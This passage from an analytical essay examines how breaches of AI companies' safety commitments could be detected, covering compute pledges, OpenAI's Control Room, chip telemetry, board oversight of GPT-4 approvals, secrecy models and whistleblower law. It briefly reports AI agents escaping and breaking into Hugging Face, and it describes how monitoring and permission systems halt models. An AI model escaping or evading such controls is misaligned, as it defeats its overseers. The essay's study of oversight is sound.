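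Both could be right, because OpenAI has far more computing now than it had in 2023. A fifth of what it had secured by then may be a small part of what it uses today, and the four years do not end until July 2027. The company might technically keep the promise by devoting a lot of computing to safety near the end, long after it disbanded the team that was supposed to benefit. Whether it has kept the promise will increasingly depend on which projects count. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needs of the work it covers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. That is a different 20% from the one in the pledge, but if monitoring counts as a safety effort, OpenAI could perhaps meet the broader version of its promise without giving alignment researchers any more computing.

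OpenAI could have avoided most of this argument by telling its staff in 2023 what the total was in chip-hours, how much was due each year and which projects would count. It could have told them this without publishing anything a competitor could use.

### What companies and researchers have built

Companies already have much of the runs table, because engineers need a list of jobs to share out chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research finding that the data cloud providers already collect covers the core indicators a regulator would need. Common software for managing machine learning projects can also record which run produced which checkpoint. But a company's teams may not all use the same system or the same names, and even a company searching hard can overlook a checkpoint, as OpenAI did in July.

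OpenAI has since built something close to the use table for its research. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system connected to every research workload that generates model output, including training, evaluation and data processing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026) that the system checks whether a job still has permission to run each time it requests more output from a model. Staff or automated monitors can withdraw that permission, and the model stops within 35 seconds. The model's output also stops if Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it. The system already covers all research on OpenAI's frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research.

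OpenAI built Control Room to stop dangerous behaviour, not to check promises. But a system that looks up a job's permission could also look up whether testing of the checkpoint has ended. In the example, such a system would have refused the research agent's first request on 15 June, which would have prevented the breach. The testers and any pilot group would need exemptions, each recorded in the approvals table with a name and a date. A company using such a system would also have to decide in advance what it means by "use", because the software has to apply some definition.

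Researchers have made quick progress in 2026 on physical measurements of chips, mostly on telling training apart from other work. Chips report their own power, temperature and clock speed. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses these readings to detect training even when an operator is trying to disguise it. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) accepts that readings taken once a second can reliably detect language model training if the operator is honest. But it argues that the operator controls the software that takes the readings, and that a better detector cannot make up for false data. It therefore uses physical signals that a separate instrument can measure.

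*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines what a reviewer could learn further from the chip, at a data centre's main power meter. Thousands of chips in a training run work in step, which produces a regular pulse in their power draw that ordinary use of a model does not. In the paper's simulations, the pulse remained detectable when training and fine-tuning together drew only a tenth of the power. A meter reading alone can still mislead, because climate simulations and other heavy computing also draw a lot of power for long periods, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examined how the work a company declares compares with the electric current its chips receive, which is the comparison that matters most for the runs table.

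Readings from the chips' own software are probably good enough to detect an accidental breach, because nobody is trying to fool the reviewer. Independent sensors are worth their cost when the reviewer has reason to doubt the people who run the machines. Neither kind of measurement would have caught the untested C4, which took a day to train and differed from its parent by 0.02%. The company could have caught it just by looking up one checkpoint number in two tables.

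The links would also help outside reviewers. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that a review may take longer, and so cost more, if relevant information is scattered across teams. They also describe a minimal review that relies on material such as public documents and organisation charts. A reviewer who saw only those would learn who was supposed to approve C3, but not that the research agent had been running on it for a week before anyone approved it.

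## Who inside a company can see those records together

The invented company's five tables are useful only if somebody reads them side by side. That person must have access to them, know what the company promised, and be free to object to whoever broke the promise. Few jobs at an AI company meet all these conditions.

Companies don't publish lists of who may search which logs, so the table below shows what each role can probably see, based on its work. The third column shows whether the role could have caught the two breaches involving checkpoint C3. C3's training passed 10²⁶ FLOP without the safety committee's approval, and 60 people started using C3 six days before its testing ended.

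| Role | Records it normally sees | Could it recognise the breaches? | Independent of those who would have decided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and heads of research | Summaries of everything, and any log they ask for | Yes, both, if they ask | No, they usually are the deciders |
| Staff who allocate computing power | Runs, including planned ones | The excess FLOP, if they know C3's ancestry; not the early use | Rarely, since they usually answer to the same research heads |
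| Infrastructure administrators | Runs and use, and often the databases behind every table | In principle both, but few know the promises | Rarely |
| Security staff | Access logs, which show much of the use table | The early use, if they also had the testing dates | Partly, with their own managers but the same chief executive |
| Finance | Chip contracts, bills and budgets | Neither | Partly, for the same reason |
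| Officer or group in charge of the safety framework | Evaluations and approvals | Both, if somebody supplies the runs and use tables | Often not, since it may have approved the decision |
| Internal audit | Whatever it requests, usually months later | Both, if it knows which tables to compare | Yes, if it reports to the board |
| Board | Briefings that executives prepare | Only if a briefing mentions them or a director asks for the records | Outside directors yes, executives on the board no |

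Unusually, staff who allocate computing power learn about runs before they start. When the reinforcement learning team asked for chips for run R4, the earlier runs behind C3 already came to 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and R4 needed another 2.1 × 10²⁵. Anyone who knew that R4 built on those runs, and that there was a limit, could have added these figures on 11 May, the day R4 started, and seen that the total would pass the limit about 17 days later.

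An infrastructure administrator might be able to answer all four of the previous section's questions in an afternoon, but has no reason to ask them and may not be allowed to browse the records. Security software is also designed to notice people who open files from many teams, because thieves do that, so an employee piecing together a breach can look much like a spy in an access log. In its 2024 security plans, Anthropic described automated detection of access to its most valuable information. Such detection is sensible, but it makes it riskier for employees to investigate unofficially.

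Finance staff would miss both breaches involving C3, but the contracts they handle can matter for other promises, such as OpenAI's pledge of 20% of the computing power it had secured.

Internal auditors seem the natural people to review these records together. In banks, auditors who report to a committee of the board routinely check whether managers followed the rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed, adapts this model. It separates the executives who manage a risk from an executive who monitors them and does not run research or products, and it adds an assurance role for somebody like a head of internal audit. But the companies have published little about what such auditors examine. An auditor trained to check expense claims and passwords could confirm that every line of the approvals table was signed without thinking to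 ask when people had started using each model.

### The people with the widest view

The chief executive and heads of research can ask for any record and will normally get it. They also make most of the decisions that could break a commitment. If a breach is accidental, they are good people to catch it, since they have the access and nothing to hide. But if one of them ordered or tolerated it, the company needs somebody else to uncover the breach.

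Leaders can also have access to records without knowing that they exist. The leaders who restarted OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026 could have gotten the agents' messages by asking, but they didn't know there were any. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs of the agents' escape. No court has tested that allegation yet. If OpenAI missed the signs, its executives' wide access didn't help, but if it ignored them, someone with enough access to act decided not to.

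Independent people have the opposite problem. An outside director may have every reason to object to a breach but works from what executives choose to present, as NASA's reviewers worked from the booster group's own engineering. A typical safeguard gives the board a regular count of the problems employees have reported. This is a good way to learn about breaches that employees recognise, but they may not recognise one that is spread across teams.

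An update that lists no reports might be only weak evidence that no breach occurred. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a breach in any quarter, and nobody reports a breach that did not happen. If employees would report 80% of real breaches, an update with no reports lowers the chance of a breach to 0.4%. If they would report only 5%, because hardly anyone has all the facts, the same update lowers it only to 1.9%. A director can't tell from the update which reporting rate applies.

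### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out its policy. The officer approves development and deployment decisions that the policy covers, reviews major contracts for consistency with it, and makes judgement calls about what it means. Apart from the chief executive, nobody at the company seems better placed to notice a breach. Through contract reviews, the officer could also learn facts from outside the company, such as a partner's use of a model or a contractor's training work.

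The officer may also have approved the action in question, based on their own interpretation of the rule. In October 2024 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, according to AI Productivity. A chief scientist can understand an evaluation without help and get an answer from any research team, but has an obvious interest in the research going ahead. An officer from outside research would be more independent but might be easier to put off with excuses.

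The chief executive and the officer together approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on whether its risk assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy as a result. They then "promptly" share the decision, the report and colleagues' criticisms of it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and it has the power to choose a majority of the company's directors. Sharing the criticisms is useful because trustees can see what staff objected to as well as what executives concluded, although they normally see all this after the decision.

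As an exception, the board and the Trust must both approve the report when Anthropic relies heavily on what it calls marginal risk, the argument that its model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. They can therefore veto an argument that would tempt any company in a race, though the executives who draft the report decide how to argue it.

The board gets quarterly updates on reports of possible noncompliance, including reports that turned out to be unfounded. If three teams each raise a small worry and investigators separately find each one unfounded, a director who reads all three reports might see a connection, provided the updates contain enough detail.

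In April 2026, with version 3.2 of its policy, Anthropic gave the Trust regular briefings on training, evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses. It also let the Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic otherwise requires an external review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model capable of automating AI research, which GovAI calls "a very high bar". The Trust can now request one at any time, so trustees who doubt a briefing can seek outside evidence.

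External reviewers mainly read the Risk Report, though, which largely describes the company as of a single date up to 30 days before publication. The 16-day breach in March could start and finish between two such dates, with everything in order on both. Anthropic has tried to close this gap by requiring each report to discuss notable departures from its safeguards, even temporary ones, and decisions to use certain models internally since the last report. But people can report only the departures they know about. A reviewer who compares the report's claims with one another would find a contradiction between them, but would not discover that an entry was missing from a log.

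Anthropic's plans also include something close to a combined record. It wants to centralise logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them, a state it calls "eyes on everything". The problems it lists include security threats, worrying behaviour by people or AI systems inside the company, and training that conflicts with its published principles for its models. The list doesn't include broken promises about testing, although the same logs would probably show them. Anthropic has not named who will be able to search the logs, but whoever can will have a wider view than the officer, the board or the Trust has now.

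### Oversight at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs, and senior management can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

The advisory group combines several kinds of expertise, so it can recognize the importance of a fact that means nothing to the team that has it. For the early use of C3, the group would have had the Capabilities Report and its dates, but its members would have found nothing wrong unless someone also showed them the log of internal use. They also work for the executives they advise.

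The committee is further from those executives than it used to be. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a member when the company created it in May 2024 but left that September. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who "may have one of the most important roles in the tech industry", according to the headline of *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it negotiated with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who announced that he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Under the new structure, Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and attends meetings of the company's own board as an observer.

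The committee has a good deal of independence, and its power to delay a release is serious. But it uses that power at the moment of release, and a breach in internal use or training may be over before a release is discussed. OpenAI has said that the committee reviewed the company's changes after the Hugging Face break-in, but it has not said whether the committee knew about the agents' message board before then.

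Most oversight of Google DeepMind happens inside Google, a much larger company. The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework named three bodies that might review the company's plans when a model approached a dangerous capability: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was carrying out the framework. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg led that council in 2025, so, like Anthropic's officer, it knew the research well but had limited distance from it. The Trust and Compliance Council is further from the research but presumably depends more on what DeepMind tells it.

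The board of Alphabet, Google's parent, is above them and oversees a search engine, an advertising business and well over 150,000 employees. Its directors would probably hear about a date in a DeepMind evaluation only if something had already gone badly wrong. But Alphabet already has experienced compliance and audit departments, which a younger company would have to build. Google has published less than Anthropic about what its councils receive and how often, so it is hard to compare the two companies further.

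### OpenAI's board and GPT-4

OpenAI's board had outside directors, a legal duty to put the company's mission first, and the power to dismiss the chief executive. In 2022 and 2023 it still struggled to find out whether the company was following its own safety procedures.

OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documentation and found that only one of the three had approval (TBPN Digest, 2025).

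Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before its release and without the joint board's approval. According to Windows Central, which also draws on the Journal's reporting, an independent director learned of the test from an employee just after a board meeting that Altman had attended. The directors were the people entitled to know about the test, but they might easily have left the building without hearing of it.

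In the summer of 2023 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, caught a third discrepancy. She has testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked under oath whether she believed he was telling the truth. Hagey had earlier identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. According to AI Directory, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer at the time, whose account did not match Altman's, and she sent the model through the safety board anyway.

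OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. In a podcast interview the following May, she said the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, as Silicon UK reported. She also said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) also covers the interview.

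OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that a law firm's review had found that the board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or security. His reply addressed the directors' motives but left open whether what they had heard about the approvals was true.

The subject came up again in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where jurors heard from former directors Toner and Tasha McCauley (Fortune, 2026). "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," Toner testified, according to Daily Journal. MEXC's *Altman denies deception as Musk trial puts OpenAI’s future on the line* (2026) reported that Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He may well have been mistaken about the approvals rather than dishonest, since a chief executive also hears many summaries. Microsoft at first denied that its Indian test had used any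 OpenAI model, then acknowledged using an early version of GPT-4. The denial may also have been an honest mistake by a spokesman who had asked the wrong team.

Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI researcher who testified about the Indian test, said she wanted safety processes "we know are being followed reliably". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own AI company. The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). His suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not settle what the board was told about GPT-4.

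The evidence is uneven. Murati and Campbell both gave their accounts under oath. The story of the three enhancements rests mainly on Hagey's reporting from insiders, and nobody has published the approval documents. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, calls Hagey's reporting by far the best-researched account of the affair. The story also fits Toner's more general complaint, but she is a party to the dispute.

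If the accounts are right, none of these problems took a sophisticated search to find. Toner had to look at one list of approvals, and Murati had to ask one lawyer. To discover the Indian test from records, a director would have had to compare the joint board's approvals with records of the model's use, which belonged to Microsoft. In each case, somebody got past the summary to a document or a person behind it, twice because they decided to check and once by luck. A board that can see the approvals table at any time doesn't have to depend on luck or on someone deciding to check.

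Access would not have solved everything. TBPN Digest reports that the directors also felt they lacked the technical depth to judge the risks of OpenAI's models, and that they were deadlocked for a year over which AI safety expert to add. When the board acted, it relied heavily on evidence from Murati and Ilya Sutskever, who was both a director and the company's chief scientist. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The independent directors therefore got much of what they needed from insiders with a wide view of the company, and had to wait until those insiders were ready to share it.

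### Anthropic's review of its first year

Anthropic's 2024 review of its policy went much better. The company looked for its own shortfalls, published four of them and changed its procedures, all without a dispute or lawsuit. It judged that each shortfall had posed minimal risk.

The first three, already described, were the evaluations that finished three days late, the tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the missing safety margin. The fourth concerned tests of whether a model could work on its own. The policy named placeholder tasks, and the evaluators replaced them with tasks they thought better measured the intended standard, which was work that takes an expert two to eight hours. On one reading of an ambiguous passage, Anthropic should also have updated the policy.

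All four faults are about evaluations, and someone with the policy and the evaluation team's records could have found every one of them. To find the late tests, they needed two dates and the three-month rule. Nobody had to look at training runs, internal use or approvals. The review is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will admit small faults, but weak evidence that it could have found a breach spread across teams. There may have been no such breach, but outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic has not described which records its reviewers searched.

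The first policy required Anthropic to evaluate its models every three months and also after each fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Suppose a new model uses twice the computing power of the last one, and better methods make each operation twice as useful. Effective compute has then grown fourfold, so an evaluation is due. But the infrastructure team sees only the doubling in computing power and the researchers see only the doubling in efficiency, so each would think no evaluation was due yet. A missed evaluation of this kind would be harder to find than a missed three-month deadline, because finding it requires both teams' figures rather than just a calendar.

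Anthropic responded to the late evaluations partly by relaxing the rule. It clarified how to measure the interval and extended it from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. The three extra days had gone into improving the tests. The argument is reasonable, since a rule that produces rushed evaluations is probably a bad one. But the same company missed the deadline, judged how much that mattered, and set the new deadline, so it helps to have someone outside the company review those decisions.

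Anthropic now commits to regular internal reviews and, about once a year, a third-party review of whether it followed its main procedures. An outside reviewer could easily spot a three-day delay, but would have to ask for the log of internal use, and Anthropic would have to provide it, to find a model that staff used before its testing ended.

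## How many people have to know

If a breach is accidental, perhaps nobody at the company knows about it. If it is deliberate or tolerated, at least one person understands what is happening, and usually a few others have to help or ignore it. Outsiders who rely on employees to report breaches are counting on one of these people to speak up eventually.

### A simple model of keeping a secret

Suppose that *N* people know the whole secret, that each has the same chance *p* of revealing it in any year, and that they decide independently. Then:

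chance that the secret survives *t* years = (1 − *p*)ᴺᵗ

If *p* is 1%, a group of 30 has about a 74% chance of keeping the secret for a year, and a group of 500 has less than a 1% chance. The chance depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years, so 30 people are as likely to stay silent for ten years as 300 people are for one year, at about 5%.

Only people who could recognise the breach count towards *N*. In the March example, 800 engineers used the coding assistant, but they could not tell from using it that testing was unfinished. If five managers had all the facts, *N* is 5 and there is a 95% chance that the secret lasts a year. If nobody had all the facts, *N* is zero and the formula gives 100%, however many years pass.

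People who know only one part can still let it slip, and an outsider might put the parts together. Suppose a breach consists of three facts, each known to a different 100 people. If each person has a 1% chance of revealing their fact within a year, the chance that all three come out in that time is about 25%. If all 300 people knew everything, the chance of exposure would be 95%. Even 1% is probably too high for a fact as dull as the date a test ended. At 0.1%, the chance that all three facts come out is below 1 in 1,000, and somebody would still have to notice that they belonged together.

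The March breach also lasted only 16 days. Even if 500 people had understood it from the start, the chance of no leak in that time would have been 80%. So leaks are a poor way to stop a short breach, though they may reveal it later.

The model's weakest assumption is that each person's chance of talking is independent of everyone else's. Colleagues share managers, contracts, loyalties and fears, so whatever keeps one of them quiet may keep them all quiet. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody in the group would ever talk, and a 50% chance that each member has a 2% chance of talking in a year. The average is still 1% per person. The chance that a group of 30 stays silent for a year rises only from 74% to 77%, but for a group of 500 it rises from under 1% to 50%. Leaders also choose whom to tell, presumably people they trust, which lowers *p* as well as *N*. However, once one person has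 spoken, others may find it easier to follow.

### Estimates from three scandals

The 1% figure is only an illustration. The best-known attempt to estimate *p* is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), by the physicist and cancer researcher David Robert Grimes, who wanted to test whether a faked Moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could have stayed secret. He estimated *p* from three real secrets, assuming that each had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out.

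| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated yearly *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unreliable forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.02% |

Even the highest of these estimates is about 0.025%. At that rate, 500 people would have an 88% chance of keeping a secret for a year. Grimes used the lowest estimate, to favor the conspirators as much as possible, and still found that no more than about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a risk of exposure below 5%. For ten years, the limit was about 1,250.

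Grimes's mathematics contained two mistakes. Kloptdatwel's *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article on a Dutch sceptics' site, pointed out that the yearly rate of leaks should be *N* times *p*. Grimes instead used the chance of at least one leak in a year, which can never exceed 1. With 500 people and a *p* of 1%, his formula gives the secret a 37% chance of surviving the year, but the true figure is under 1%. The mistake makes little difference at the tiny values of *p* in his three cases.

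The other mistake was in the equations for groups that shrink as their members die. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, noted that in one of Grimes's graphs the chance that a secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) fixed the equations in *Correction*. His conclusions assumed groups of constant size, so they did not change.

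The data are a bigger problem. The 30,000 people in the PRISM estimate are the NSA's entire staff, and Robbins suggests that only hundreds of them, or even tens, could have known. If 300 people knew, the estimate of *p* rises a hundredfold, to 0.04%. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes the same objection more generally in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He argues that you can infer little from an institution's size about how many people are in on a secret, especially if the institution is compartmentalized. He also points out that Grimes could only study secrets that came out, which would make *p* look too high. The two errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

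Grimes acknowledged both problems. He also thought that conspiracies that last probably do so because few people know about them, not because their members are unusually discreet. The journal's handling editor defended the paper in the comments on *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), replying that three estimates were better than none. That is fair, but the three estimates differ by a factor of 60 before anyone corrects the head counts.

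Hagen's most useful objection is that a leak often fails to expose the secret. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm. Little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. Peter Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before anyone took notice, although its doctors had been publishing their results in medical journals all along.

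If only one leak in four convinces anybody, a *p* of 1% is effectively 0.25%, and a secret known to 500 people has a 29% chance of lasting the year. An employee who knows only one part of a divided breach would probably convince people even less often.

### An advanced model known to a few teams

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the AI Futures Project's 2025 paper *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the first AI system to match the best human experts at every mental task would, by default, stay secret for some months. Only a few teams in an internal silo, plus leadership and security staff, would know what it could do. He guessed that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when it is publicly announced. He expected leaders to try to lengthen that gap because they would fear a public backlash, faster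 rivals and government intervention.

Under the simple model, this seems possible but risky for the company. If 100 people know and *p* is 1%, the secret has a 78% chance of lasting three months and a 47% chance of lasting nine. But Kokotajlo also expects AI to do much of the research, so a secret project would need fewer people than Google's Dragonfly (a censored search engine for China) or Maven (analysis of drone footage for the Pentagon), both of which leaked. If automation cut the group from 100 to 20, the chance of keeping the secret for nine months would rise to 86%.

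A company could also make its employees less willing to talk. Kokotajlo predicts that its leaders would tell the White House about the project early, so that the president would regard any later whistleblower as a traitor. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress, which was meant to supervise it, partly because they feared Congress would cut its funding. They failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

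Kokotajlo says he is not confident in all this. Keeping a model secret doesn't in itself break a promise, and companies routinely work on models for months before announcing them. But if a company skipped an evaluation of a secret model, only the few people who knew about the model could notice.

So far, AI companies have been bad at keeping their general situation secret. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a November story for Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, trouble controlling those models in internal tests, and disagreement about whether to release them or even train new ones. Researchers and employees also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

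These numbers are hard to reconcile with Grimes's. If 10,000 people at the two companies knew enough to be a source for this story, we would expect one leaker every 24 years at his lowest estimate and two or three a year at his highest. Axios found more than two dozen sources for a single article. Some of them may have worked elsewhere, and a reporter who calls around will hear things that nobody would have volunteered. Sharing a worry anonymously is also much easier than exposing a surveillance programme. Even so, for subjects that trouble AI staff, 1% seems closer to the truth than 0.0004%.

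The Axios story is weaker evidence about divided breaches. The sources talked about how powerful the models were and what their colleagues feared, which many people inside the companies knew and some outsiders could guess. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A source can describe a fear from memory, but would need records to show that staff had used a model too early. Kokotajlo could also accept everything in the story, since the group he describes is much smaller than the one talking to reporters.

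### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen hid its cheating on American emissions tests for more than nine years, although dozens of people probably knew about it. Its diesel cars could not meet the American limits on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers, so its engineers wrote software, called a defeat device, that recognised the standard laboratory test and switched the car into a cleaner mode. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017. The statement of facts it agreed with the US Department of Justice dates the deception from May 2006 to November 2015 and covers about 585,000 cars sold in the United States.

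Six supervisors knew, along with other employees in engine development. Engineers at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, built a similar device for larger engines, and staff at an outside engineering company in Berlin worked on the original software. The statement gives no total, but about 40 employees deleted documents in 2015, when exposure was close, which roughly indicates the group's size by then. If 40 people had known from the start and *p* had been 1%, the secret would have had only a 2% chance of lasting until August 2015. Either fewer people knew for most of that time, or they were much less likely to talk than that.

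Other staff saw work that looked normal. Employees who handled the applications to regulators had real laboratory results from the cars. People in marketing could point to official certificates when they advertised "clean diesel". In 2014 Volkswagen told customers that a software update would improve their cars, but the update also helped the software recognise a test by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. One of the six supervisors was in charge of about 10,000 people in development, and hardly any of them needed to know about the cheating.

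Some of the engineers who knew objected. In May 2006, one warned colleagues by e-mail that the software was "pure" cheating on the test and that they absolutely could not use it in the American project. That autumn, engineers took their objections to the department head, who decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught.

Some objected again after 2012, when parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They explained this to two supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. Others questioned the steering-wheel feature, but a supervisor approved it in April 2013.

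These people had all the facts, so they would have learned nothing new from linking the company's records. They reported the problem to managers who already supported the scheme, and apparently took it no further. Volkswagen also had an ombudsman's office for employees' concerns, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2015), but the scheme was not exposed that way.

Speaking up at Volkswagen probably became harder as the years passed. Every car sold added to the possible fines, and the longer employees had kept quiet, the more they had to explain. In April 2014, staff gave a supervisor a presentation on what discovery could cost the company. The supervisors chose to go on hiding the software while appearing to cooperate with regulators. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) does not model this growing pressure to stay quiet, because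 it treats leaks as a "memoryless" process, in which a secret's age does not affect the chance that someone reveals it.

By then, outsiders had found the problem without insiders' help. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, had measured the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. Two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount, although the same models passed in the laboratory. As with the mismatched checkpoint forms, the evidence was the difference between the two results.

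It took another 17 months to get an explanation. California's regulator asked increasingly specific questions and ran its own tests, while Volkswagen's staff gave false reasons and offered supposed repairs. Then the regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee ignored the script that supervisors had approved for a meeting and explained that some cars treated their emissions differently in the laboratory than on the road. An insider's disclosure did matter, but it came only after outsiders had measurements and the power to block sales.

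Some Volkswagen employees were reluctant to talk even after the diesel scandal became public. German media reported that this was hampering the company's own investigators, and in November 2015 Volkswagen offered an amnesty with a tight deadline. It later paid $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and sentenced a former head of diesel development to four and a half years in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025).

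Volkswagen is an extreme case, famous partly because the secret lasted so long, but it is still a reason for caution about any system that depends on somebody coming forward. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are, because that depends on "the number and loyalty of accomplices", which are roughly *N* and *p* in the simple model. They count interviews with staff as a separate check, and the August 2015 meeting suggests why, since somebody who would never go to a regulator may still refuse to lie to one.

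Insiders matter more for exposing a breach at an AI company than they did at Volkswagen. Anyone could buy one of the diesel cars and measure its emissions. Outsiders can also test a released model, but in March nobody outside the invented company could have tried its coding assistant, let alone found out when staff began using it. Unless outsiders have a right to see the company's records, they can learn of a breach in internal use only from the company or its employees.

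## What the law asks of an employee who knows only one part

Whistleblower laws exist to reduce the risk that employees will lose their jobs for reporting a possible breach. Most of these laws protect employees even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had good enough reason to believe what they reported and took it to somebody on an approved list. When a breach is divided across teams, it is hard to say whether knowing one part is reason enough.

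The legal requirements depend on which part the employee knows. Suppose an evaluator at the invented company is testing checkpoint 41 in March. On the 13th, the day after security staff opened the office coding assistant to 800 engineers, she notices that it has become much better, and in the same ways as the checkpoint she is testing. She knows that the company promised to finish testing a model before staff used it, and that her own tests run until the 25th. She correctly suspects that staff are already using checkpoint 41, but she couldn't prove it because she doesn't know that "assistant-next" is that checkpoint.

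### California's two laws

Breaking a public promise is not always illegal, and many whistleblower laws cover only reports of lawbreaking. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) closes part of this gap by requiring developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The penalty for failing to comply is up to $1 million per violation. If the invented company is that large and its promise is in its framework, the evaluator suspects a violation of state law. She has much less to report if an executive made the promise only in an interview.

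SB 53 has its own protections for a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The evaluator very probably qualifies. The engineer who switched the assistant to a new model on 9 March probably doesn't, although that engineer knows the date the evaluator would need. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An earlier draft would have protected contractors as well as employees, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

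Covered employees may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. They may report a violation of SB 53's safety rules or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, which is roughly a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The evaluator would have to report a violation, because all she has seen is a model in use 12 days too early, which doesn't suggest a catastrophe.

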